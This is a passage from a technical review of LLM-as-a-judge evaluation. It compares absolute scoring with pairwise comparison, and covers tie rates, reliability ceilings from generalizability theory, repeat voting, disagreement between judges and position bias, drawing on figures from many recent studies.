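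| Judge | Prompts | Recovery by scoring | Recovery by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that comparison is generally worse for four answers. GPT-5's scores also recovered nearly four times as much in these samples as on the main 5,000 prompts, and the paper doesn't explain why. Comparison did better in a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, where replacing scores with wins raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons.

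Scoring each answer several times can also break ties, but it doesn't necessarily improve the choices much. In another test, on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

Ties do not fully explain why some judges choose badly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B each tied about 60% of pairs when scoring answers to the same sample of prompts, but Claude's scores recovered 47.7% of the possible gain and Llama's only 18.6%. Switching to a better judge can therefore matter as much as switching formats.

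### Five formats on the same answers

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges assess 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts using five formats. Three were absolute: accept or reject, a 1–5 scale and a 0–100 scale. In the other two, the judge compared each answer either with one fixed answer to the same prompt or with every other answer to it. GPT-4's existing scores for the answers served as the reference.

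The 0–100 scale offered 101 possible scores, but the judges used only 33 to 37 of them and mostly chose multiples of five. Those counts overstate how finely the judges scored, because a score used once counts as much as one used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally used levels would produce the same rate of ties. If two randomly chosen answers get the same score 10% of the time, the scale is equivalent to ten equally used levels. On the 0–100 scale, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave two answers the same score 14.3% of the time, which is equivalent to seven levels. Across the three judges and two versions of this measure, the 0–100 scale was equivalent to 7 to 12 levels and the 1–5 scale to 3 to 4.

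For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fewer ties didn't always mean better choices. The last column shows how often its highest-scoring answer was also one of GPT-4's highest-scoring answers, with ties broken at random. Choosing every answer at random would have matched 35.7% of the time.

| Format | Equally used levels | Prompts with a tie for first | Matches GPT-4's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2.0 | 78% | 50.5% |
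| 1–5 scale | 4.2 | 60% | 58.2% |
| 0–100 scale | 7.0 | 45% | 60.7% |
| Comparison with a fixed answer | 2.7 | 23% | 52.6% |
| Comparison of all pairs | 13.8 | 5% | 54.4% |

Among the absolute formats, the finer scales produced fewer ties and matched GPT-4 more often. Comparing all pairs almost eliminated ties for first place but matched GPT-4 less often than either numeric scale. This was partly because the judges saw each pair in only one order, so their preference for the first or second position affected which answer won. The result is weak evidence against pairwise comparison with balanced order. Because the reference consisted of scores, it may also have favoured the absolute formats.

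The usual agreement statistics can make a format with many ties look too good. Kendall's tau-b, for example, divides by a smaller number when a judge ties many pairs. If the correct order of three answers is A, B, C and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C, tau-b is about 0.82, although someone choosing at random between the accepted answers would pick A only half the time. Plain tau divides by all three pairs, including the tied one, and gives 0.67. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the accept-or-reject format ranked first of five by tau-b and last by plain tau.

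### What happens after training

A developer who uses a judge to choose training data cares less about agreement with GPT-4 than about how well the trained model performs. Gondara and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results in each format to pick the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, then kept the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. They also chose answers at random and by length. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, three times on each combination and three times on the full collection, producing 66 models.

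Four other judges then compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with the answers that GPT-4 had rated highest. Selecting data with a judge generally helped. When the researchers kept 50% of the answers, the models trained on data selected with the 1–5 scale had win rates 5 to 11 percentage points higher than those trained on randomly selected data, depending on which judge evaluated them.

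No format beat another under more than one of the four judges. When the researchers kept the top 10% of the data, the selections made with different formats overlapped by only about 2% on average, yet the resulting models performed about equally well. This may be because many different selections are good enough for a model of this size. The experiment could also have missed real differences between formats, because it could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points. Models trained on accept-or-reject selections did slightly worse than those trained on 1–5 selections in all 12 comparisons, which hints at a small disadvantage for the coarsest format.

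### Conference papers and a fixed pass mark

In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) tested both formats on 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They chose papers from across the quality range and used the human reviewers' average score as the reference.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read only each paper's title and abstract. For direct rating, it scored each paper from 1 to 10, using a prompt that described what each band of scores meant. For Elo, it compared pairs of papers, with ten comparisons per paper on average, and could declare a tie. Huang and Zhou then rescaled the Elo ratings so that the lowest-rated paper got a 1 and the highest-rated a 10. In both formats, a paper passed if it scored at least 6.

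| Result on 232 papers | Direct rating | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with reviewers | 0.422 | 0.410 |
| Scores between 6 and 8 | 97% | 37% |
| Below-threshold papers caught | 4.3% | 66.4% |
| Correct pass/fail decisions | 42.2% | 64.2% |
| Kappa for those decisions | 0.034 | 0.267 |

The two methods ordered the papers about equally well. The 95% interval for the difference in rank correlation ran from −0.127 to 0.151, so either method could be somewhat better. They led to very different decisions, though, because direct rating put nearly every paper above the pass mark. All three human reviewers gave one paper a 1, but GPT-4o-mini gave it a 7 and called it "a novel approach" with potentially significant implications.

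Showing the judge several papers together had a smaller effect on the spread of scores. When GPT-4o-mini scored five papers in one prompt, 68% of its scores fell between 6 and 8, and the rank correlation was 0.388. Scoring papers together apparently made it use more of the scale without helping it rank the papers.

### What the rescaling contributed

Elo's advantage at the pass mark doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini recognised weak papers better when it compared them. Giving the lowest-ranked paper a 1 and the highest-ranked a 10 spreads the scores across the scale even if the comparisons are poor. The same rescaling could have widened the range of the direct ratings, but Huang and Zhou didn't apply it to them.

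A larger test shows how misleading the spread can be. Huang and Zhou repeated the main formats on all 11,513 scored submissions to the conference. They also ran a Swiss tournament, in which papers mostly meet opponents with similar records, and stretched its results in the same way. The tournament had a rank correlation of only 0.113 with the reviewers but caught 80.6% of the below-threshold papers, more than any other method. It caught so many mainly because it rejected most papers regardless of quality, including 74.9% of those that deserved to pass.

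To separate how well each method orders papers from where it places them on the scale, Huang and Zhou gave each method its own pass mark. They set it so that the method rejected as close as possible to 59.5% of the papers, the share whose average human score was below 6. For direct rating, this moved the pass mark from 6 to about 7.67. Moving a pass mark doesn't change the order of the papers, so any remaining difference between the methods must come from how well they ordered them. The decision results below exclude withdrawn papers, which left 8,655.

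| Method | Pass mark | Below-threshold papers caught | Correct decisions | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 6 | 0.5% | 40.8% | 0.004 |
| Direct rating | Adjusted | 66.9% | 57.7% | 0.112 |
| Elo | 6 | 61.4% | 55.3% | 0.076 |
| Elo | Adjusted | 62.7% | 55.6% | 0.079 |

With its own pass mark, direct rating overtook Elo. The 95% interval for its advantage in kappa was 0.006 to 0.058, so the difference is small but probably real. Direct rating also needed fewer calls, since it averaged three scores per paper while Elo used 12.5 calls per paper. On the smaller set of 232 papers, Huang and Zhou gave both methods five calls per paper, and the average of five direct ratings had a rank correlation of 0.482, compared with Elo's 0.410. Those averages still performed badly with the original pass mark of 6, because repeating a rating reduces noise but doesn't correct inflated scores.

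### How far the conference result goes

Setting the adjusted pass mark requires knowing what share of papers should fail, which Huang and Zhou took from the human scores. A conference screening new papers would have to estimate that share. If people scored a random sample of 100 papers, the estimate would normally be within about 10 percentage points of the true share. Last year's failure rate would also work if the quality of submissions hadn't changed much. Without such information, neither format can supply a meaningful pass mark, since Elo ratings show only how papers compare with one another.

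The adjustment also doesn't make the judge good enough to reject papers on its own. Rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time, more often than either method. A single human reviewer, compared with the average of the others, reached a kappa of 0.341, three times the best result for GPT-4o-mini.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a stronger judge with access to full papers might get more from comparison. Huang and Zhou also tried two other models on the 232 papers, but both did worse. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rank correlation with the reviewers was −0.004 for direct ratings and 0.042 for Elo ratings. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.194 for direct ratings and 0.035 for Elo ratings. Comparison also doesn't always widen the range of scores, since gpt-oss-120b's Elo ratings put 75% of papers in a single one-point band after stretching.

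The study may understate what comparison can do, because Huang and Zhou updated Elo ratings one result at a time instead of fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. On the full set, ratings based on 15 comparisons per paper had a correlation of only 0.811 with ratings based on 25, so much of the variation came from which papers happened to be paired. But going from 15 to 25 comparisons raised the correlation with human scores only from 0.132 to 0.142, so adding more probably wouldn't have helped much.

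### Preferences that don't appear in the scores

Sound recordings allow a more direct test of whether a judge detects a difference that its scores don't reflect, because researchers can change one property of a recording and nothing else. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* with judges that assess speech quality from audio. They presented each pair of recordings in both orders and counted a tie as half a win.

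One of these judges, SQ-LLM, scores clips from 1 to 5. When the researchers made clips 6 decibels louder, it gave every clip the same score as before, but in direct comparisons the louder version won 59.1% of the time. Another, UniSRM, gave 86% of clips the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but in comparisons it strongly preferred the originals, choosing the padded clips only 6.9% of the time.

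These judges detected differences too small to change a whole-number score. That fits the explanation that the compression happens when a judge reports a score, at least for these two changes. A finer scale or averaged token probabilities might have revealed the same preferences, but Huo and colleagues didn't test either.

A preference that appears only in comparisons may not reflect quality. The louder clips contained the same speech, so volume shouldn't have counted in their favour. Human listeners also preferred them, 61.2% of the time, which shows that people can mistake loudness for quality too. Five judges preferred a wordier version of a sentence to a simpler one with the same meaning 70.7% of the time on average. Listeners chose the wordier version 54.7% of the time, which is not clearly different from an even split, so giving both versions the same score would have been closer to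 the listeners' view.

### When breaking a tie helps

GPT-4o-mini gave its highest score to 87 of the 232 conference papers, so its scores couldn't identify a top 20. Elo ratings from pairwise comparisons could, and 55% of the papers in that top 20 had scored 6 or higher with human reviewers. Drawing 20 papers at random from the 87 tied ones would have done about as well, averaging 61%. The comparisons separated the tied papers, but apparently not by quality. By contrast, GPT-5's comparisons were right on 78.5% of the chat answers to which it had given tied scores.

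Recalibration helps in the opposite situation, when the scores are already in the right order but in the wrong place on the scale. Moving the pass mark turned nearly useless decisions about papers into somewhat better ones. Landesberg applied a similar correction, which changes scores but keeps their order, to five judges, and their overall correlation with the reference rose by about 23% on average. Recovery didn't improve (it fell by 0.3 percentage points), because the correction couldn't change which answer to a prompt scored highest.

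Other studies suggest that the amount by which comparison improves the ranking varies widely, even among recent judges. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash assess 4,897 records from a collection of news items with human ratings. On one set of ratings, direct scores from 1 to 7 ordered about 68% of pairs the way people did, and comparisons did so for 70 to 71%. On the two other sets, the gain ranged from almost nothing to about 4 percentage points.

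*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) found a larger benefit when judges assessed attempts at simulated control tasks. Comparisons were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than scores, and the gap was wider for the stronger judge. Yu also trained a program to land using only a judge's comparisons. It learned to meet an extra requirement stated in words, but it landed far less often than a program trained on perfect comparisons. Most early attempts were failures of almost equal quality, and the judge's comparisons of them were barely more accurate than chance.

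A stronger judge can also make comparison unnecessary. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), six open-weight models estimated how hard medical exam questions were for real candidates. Comparing questions worked better than rating them one at a time. The best system combined comparisons with other information, including how models did on the questions, and had rank correlations with the true difficulty of 0.447 and 0.494 on two exams. A single rating per question from Claude Opus 5 did about as well, at 0.443 and 0.488. Opus 5 didn't compare questions, so the study doesn't show whether comparison would have improved its ranking.

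Judge strength alone therefore doesn't predict whether comparison will help. A small test on the intended task is more informative: developers can take pairs that the judge scored the same, have it compare each pair in both orders, and check the verdicts against human preferences. If the verdicts match those preferences only about half the time, comparing every pair would require more judge calls without improving the ranking.

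## Whether the verdict survives a repeat or a change of judge

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still disagree with other judges, and several judges can agree on a wrong answer. Repeatability, agreement and correctness therefore need separate tests. Developers can test repeatability by rerunning a prompt, and agreement by giving the same prompt to another model. Testing correctness requires human labels or an answer key.

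A single pairwise judge can rank systems reliably even if its verdicts on close calls change when repeated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) averaged over many questions and very unequal systems, and calculated that one such judge could rank the systems with a reliability of up to 0.986 out of 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) repeated individual close calls 50 times each and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority.

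### Splitting the variance

Anand used generalizability theory to study how well a benchmark separates systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt configuration. The theory comes from educational measurement and splits the variation in scores by source, such as raters, test items and occasions. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and LLM raters on a Chinese language exam.

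If every system answers the same questions and the same judges score all the answers, a hard question or a strict judge lowers every system's score without changing the gaps between systems. The gaps do change if a question suits one system better than the others, or if a judge favors one system more than the other judges do.

Let *S* be the variance between systems, *Q* the system-by-question variance and *J* the system-by-judge variance. *R* is everything left over, including noise between runs. With *n* questions, *k* judges and one run each:

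error = *Q*/*n* + *J*/*k* + *R*/(*n* × *k*)

reliability = *S*/(*S* + error)

With a single judge, *k* is 1. Adding questions shrinks *Q*/*n* and *R*/*n* towards zero but doesn't affect *J*, so reliability can't rise above this ceiling:

ceiling = *S*/(*S* + *J*)

If a judge overrates one system's answers by 0.2 points on average, adding a thousand more questions makes the average score more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Adding judges helps because they may not share that bias.

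Anand's variances for MT-Bench questions, scored from 0 to 5, imply these reliabilities:

| Questions | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 25 | 0.80 |
| 80 | 5 | 0.81 |

A second judge helps about as much as 270 more questions. Anand reports that MT-Bench needs 25 judges to reach 0.8, a conventional threshold, but that figure assumes only 30 questions. With so few questions, no number of judges can get above about 0.82. With MT-Bench's full 80 questions, five judges would be enough.

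### What moves the ceiling

The main experiment covered 42 systems, made up of 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine judges scored each answer three times with one general rubric. Anand had included three of them to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge reached through a different provider. Leaving those three out raised every ceiling:

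| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| A set chosen to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

A benchmark therefore has no single ceiling, and a reliability figure means little unless the researchers name the judges it covers.

Changing the prompt had a similar effect. Anand rescored MT-Bench questions with the benchmark's own template, its 1–10 scale, and GPT-4's reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding. For the same 38 systems, 33 questions and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3, with no increase in calls per judge. The template, scale and reference answers changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. Reference answers are a plausible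 cause, since they give every judge the same standard of correctness.

Differences in how judges use the scale can also lower the ceiling. One judge might give three systems average scores of 2, 3 and 4, while another gives them 2.6, 3 and 3.4. The judges agree on the order and are equally severe, but the different gaps still count as system-by-judge variance. Pairwise judges don't give scores, so much of this disagreement should disappear, although a noisier judge's win rates will still be closer to 50%.

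### The ceiling for pairwise comparison

For the pairwise test, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 questions. They made each comparison twice in each order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so Anand averaged the two orders. *S* was then 0.0801 and *J* was 0.0011, which gives the ceiling of 0.986.

The test was small. After Anand dropped incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 questions remained, and the 95% interval for the ceiling ran from 0.934 to 1.000. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10% to 87%, and such a wide range raises *S* and therefore the ceiling. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 or 0.974, depending on which answer came first, and the interval for the lower figure extended down to 0.824.

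Anand argues that the advantage over absolute ratings is larger than this uncertainty, since even 0.824 is above the 0.600 to 0.798 measured for ratings. But those rating figures are mostly the nine-judge ceilings. With six current judges, absolute ratings reached 0.929 and 0.918 on two of the four question sets. The pairwise test also used a different panel and mix of systems. It supports the claim that judges disagree less when they compare answers, but it doesn't establish how much less. It also doesn't show whether another baseline would give the same ranking, and Xu and colleagues found that this does not always happen.

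Any reliability ratio depends on how much the scored items differ. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge whose error rate on checklist verdicts stayed at 4.72%. Changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved a common reliability coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

For someone comparing two similar systems, the smallest detectable difference is more useful, because it doesn't depend on *S*:

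smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

For one pairwise judge with balanced order, the smallest detectable difference in win rate was 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. Even with unlimited questions, *J* alone would keep it at about 9.2 points. A real difference of exactly the detectable size would pass the 95% test only about half the time. These win-rate figures can't be compared with the 0.63 points that Anand calculated for MT-Bench ratings, which is on a 0–5 scale.

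Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from published papers. The median was 7.0 points, and 37 of the 53 were smaller than one judge could detect at the benchmarks' usual sizes. Those papers used other judges and baselines, so their detection limits may differ. Still, a judge that easily separates GPT-3.5 Turbo from GPT-5.4 mini may be unable to separate two versions of one training method.

### Repeating close calls

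Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were hard to rank. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o each answered 29 questions, and their answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compared each pair 50 times, with ties allowed, and also scored each answer individually 50 times.

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1 mini, but the medians were 4% and 6%. Most questions produced steady verdicts, but each judge had flip rates above 20% on eight of the 29. The highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1 mini's most common verdict was a tie.

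Some of these flips may have been caused by answer order rather than chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the answers between repeats. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and setting it to zero cut the average flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the model, but changes in order could also explain them.

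The judges often picked a clear winner even though their average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 points (GPT-4o mini) or 0.36 points (GPT-4.1 mini). Yagubyan concludes that comparison can exaggerate differences that barely exist, but the scores don't quite support this. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60, so two averages of 50 scores would differ by only about 0.1 points by chance. The gaps were two to four times that, which suggests many of the preferences were consistent but small on a scale where nearly everything got a 9. The study had no human verdicts to show whether these preferences reflected quality.

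### Why rankings hold when verdicts flip

A ranking averages over many verdicts, so random flips largely cancel. If 13.6% of verdicts flip independently and there are no ties, the flips add noise to a win rate with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points over 24 questions and 1.5 over 500. This noise matters little when systems' win rates range from 10% to 87%, but it can easily reverse the order of two systems that are a point apart.

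In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) found that individual verdicts can change between repeated runs even when the top-ranked models stay the same. Four judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline, in ten runs at temperature zero. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, two runs disagreed on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons. All the changes came from 12.5% of the comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The top one, top three and top five models were still the same in all ten runs. On AlpacaEval 2, two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs.

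Some judges were less stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts, but the provider may have returned some stored responses, which would make the judge look more stable than it is.

The choice of questions made the rankings more uncertain than these flips did. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the Arena-Hard ranking were too close to separate with 95% confidence, and removing all of Gemini's run-to-run noise did not reduce that number.

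### How many repeats a majority needs

Yagubyan also calculated how often a smaller number of votes would match the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched it 86.6% of the time. Three votes were enough for 90% and 11 for 95%. On the 15 questions with average flip rates of at least 10%, it took 15 votes to reach 90% and more than 50 to reach 95%.

A simple calculation shows why close calls need so many. Suppose a judge favours one answer with a fixed probability, each vote is independent and there are no ties. These are the chances that the majority goes to the favoured answer:

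| Chance in one vote | 3 votes | 11 votes | 51 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 75% | 84% | 97% | over 99% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 93% |

Repeats therefore settle easy cases faster than close ones. If a judge's votes are still split after a dozen repeats, it may make more sense to record a tie than to pay for more votes.

Repeat voting makes sense when a particular verdict matters, such as which of two answers to send to a customer. When the goal is to rank systems, the same calls are better used on new questions. A repeat reduces only the noise between runs, while a new question also reduces the error from the choice of questions. In Anand's calculations for absolute ratings, a single run was best at every budget. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, the best split was 30 questions and four judges.

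More votes also make the majority more likely to match the judge's usual choice, even if that choice is wrong. If a judge prefers the worse answer 75% of the time, a majority of 11 votes will choose it 97% of the time.

### Changing the judge

Different judges usually disagree more than repeated runs of the same judge do. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges' scores for the same answer was two to four times that between ten runs of one judge. Some of the disagreement between judges was only a difference in severity, which doesn't affect rankings. On faithfulness to the source text, for example, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823.

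Pairwise verdicts also change with the judge. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions, with a kappa of 0.51. Ayyagari tested 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every run with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but only eight held for every judge tested.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against treating pairwise judges as interchangeable. Five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Chatbot Arena contests, in both orders, and Han and Kim compared the verdicts with the human votes. They repeated 500 of the contests to see whether each judge gave the same verdict three times. Human voters clearly preferred one chatbot in 23 pairs, and the last column below counts the pairs for which up to 100 verdicts didn't reliably reproduce that preference.

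| Judge | Same verdict all three times | Kendall's tau with human ranking | Pairs not reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 0.89 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87% | 0.67 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 81% | 0.17 | 16 |

GPT-6 Luna's verdicts were fairly repeatable, but it ordered 15 of the 36 pairs of chatbots differently from the voters. Flash-Lite and Haiku each differed from the voters on only two pairs, so Luna must have disagreed with each of them on at least 13. Collecting more verdicts from Luna wouldn't have fixed this. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

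These judges disagreed far more than one would expect from a ceiling of 0.986. Han and Kim's chatbots were all from 2025 and probably closer in quality than Anand's systems, and a panel with one outlier has a larger *J*. Another judge may therefore disagree even when the ceiling measured on one panel is high.

Checking a result with a second judge helped only when one of the two was poor. Luna's verdicts gave statistically significant conclusions on 14 of the 23 pairs, and seven of those matched the voters. When Han and Kim kept only the conclusions that Haiku shared, seven of the remaining eight matched, but this left 15 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one where both contradicted the voters.

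### When judges agree on the wrong answer

A panel of judges can become more reliable without becoming much more accurate. On SummEval's news summaries, Anand found that increasing the panel from one judge to nine and the sample from 10 articles to 50 raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau with the experts' ranking of the summarisation systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

Votes add less information when judges make the same mistakes. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

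effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label from 100 people served as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

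The same happened with pairwise comparison on RewardBench, where the nine judges were worth only 1.99 independent votes. Their majority was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. Repeating one judge is even less effective at removing its lasting errors, because every vote shares all of them.

Comparing judges with human votes can overstate how often the judges are wrong together. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Chatbot Arena team in which 12 judges were unanimous but matched the human voter only 60.6% of the time. Each contest had a single voter, whose choice may have been unusual, so the disagreements include both shared judge errors and ordinary differences in taste.

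Changing the prompt can reveal weak verdicts even when the judges are unanimous. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) describes a Chatbot Arena contest in which every judge chose the answer that the human voter had rejected, but swapping the answers changed the judges' probabilities more than in almost any other contest. The researchers combined this sensitivity with two measures of uncertainty and disagreement into a risk score that needs no human labels. Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 27% of the time on average. Among the half of items with the lowest risk scores, the error rate was 14.7%.

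## The effect of which answer comes first

Position bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused by which answer comes first. Swapping two answers in a prompt can't change which is better, so if a judge picks the first answer both before and after a swap, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. Pairwise comparison creates this bias by presenting answers in an order, which doesn't happen when a judge rates one answer on its own.

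Order can still matter in absolute rating if the prompt contains some other list, such as several answers to be rated together. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, found that position bias grew with the number of answers the judge had to choose from. Part of that increase is due to chance, because a judge choosing at random repeats its choice half the time with two answers and a quarter of the time with four.

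The order of the levels in a rubric can also affect absolute ratings. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score single answers with a five-level rubric, listing the levels in ten different orders. Each level appeared equally often in each position, so a judge unaffected by order would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the level listed last 31.4% of the time and the level listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B showed the opposite preference, and GPT-OSS-120B showed almost none. Changing the order of the rubric changed the top-scoring answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. For judges that benefited from averaging over ten orders, averaging over three gave about two-thirds of the improvement in agreement with human scores.

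### A bonus for the first slot

A small addition to the Bradley–Terry model describes position bias in a comparison. The gap in strength between A and B sets the log-odds that A wins, and the judge adds a constant bonus for the answer in the first slot:

log-odds that A wins = gap + bonus, if A comes first

log-odds that A wins = gap − bonus, if A comes second

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges and fitted this model to the roughly 381,000 that weren't ties. The bonus differed between judges in both size and sign, and a negative bonus means that the judge favours the second answer. These are the win rates with a bonus of 0.5:

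| Gap | A wins when first | A wins when second | Average | Without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 43% | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 82% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

With a gap of 0.2, which answer is the favourite depends on the order, but with a gap of 2, A is the clear favourite whether it comes first or second. In both cases, A's average win rate across the two orders is close to its unbiased win rate.

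### Why close pairs suffer most

The bonus in the table is the same for both pairs, but it distorts the verdict on the close pair far more. A judge that always picked the answer with the better odds would change its verdict when the order is swapped on exactly those pairs whose gap is smaller than the bonus. A forced choice adds to the problem because a judge that finds no difference in quality must still pick an answer, and it can always use position to break the tie.

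The bonus an answer gets from its position might also grow when the judge sees little difference between the two answers. Flipped verdicts on close pairs can't show whether it does, because even a constant bonus would flip them when the order is swapped.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues in which position bias was strongest when the answers were close in quality. Yagubyan's results for one judge are consistent with this. On pairs that were hard to rank, GPT-4o mini's majority verdict was for the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

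*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines more directly which pairs flip, with a less clear result. Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, each in about a tenth of the article's length, and four judges compared the summaries in both orders. Pairs on which a judge flipped had an average similarity of 0.876, measured by comparing numerical representations of the summaries' meaning. This was almost the same as the average of 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner.

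Zarei and colleagues still think judges fall back on position when two answers are close in quality, and that nearly all the pairs were close enough for this to happen. That is plausible, but similarity is a poor measure of the difference in quality, because two summaries can match almost word for word while one gets a key number wrong. When the judges could answer "Equal", the pairs they called equal in both orders were somewhat more alike (0.893) than the pairs on which they picked an answer both times (0.865).

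### How much the bias varies

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked several LLM judges to compare the two similar answers. Most judges favoured the answer shown first. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reports that GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second.

Newer judges range from almost no position bias to a great deal. *Reliability without Validity* measured how far a position's win rate was from 50% when 21 judges compared MT-Bench answers in both orders. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The paper concludes that frontier models are less biased. Its ten frontier models averaged 3.6 points and the other eleven averaged 6.2, but the average for the others drops to 4.0 without Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Those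 two judges also had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so repeating a prompt wouldn't have revealed their bias.

This measure misses biases that cancel. A judge that favours the first slot on half the pairs and the second slot on the rest would score zero, however often its verdicts flipped. Flip rates catch both kinds. For the Guardian summaries they ran from 24% to 53% under forced choice, and the direction depended on whether the article came before or after the summaries in the prompt:

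| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight cases, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge's preference for the first answer therefore depends on the prompt, and moving one block of text can reverse it.

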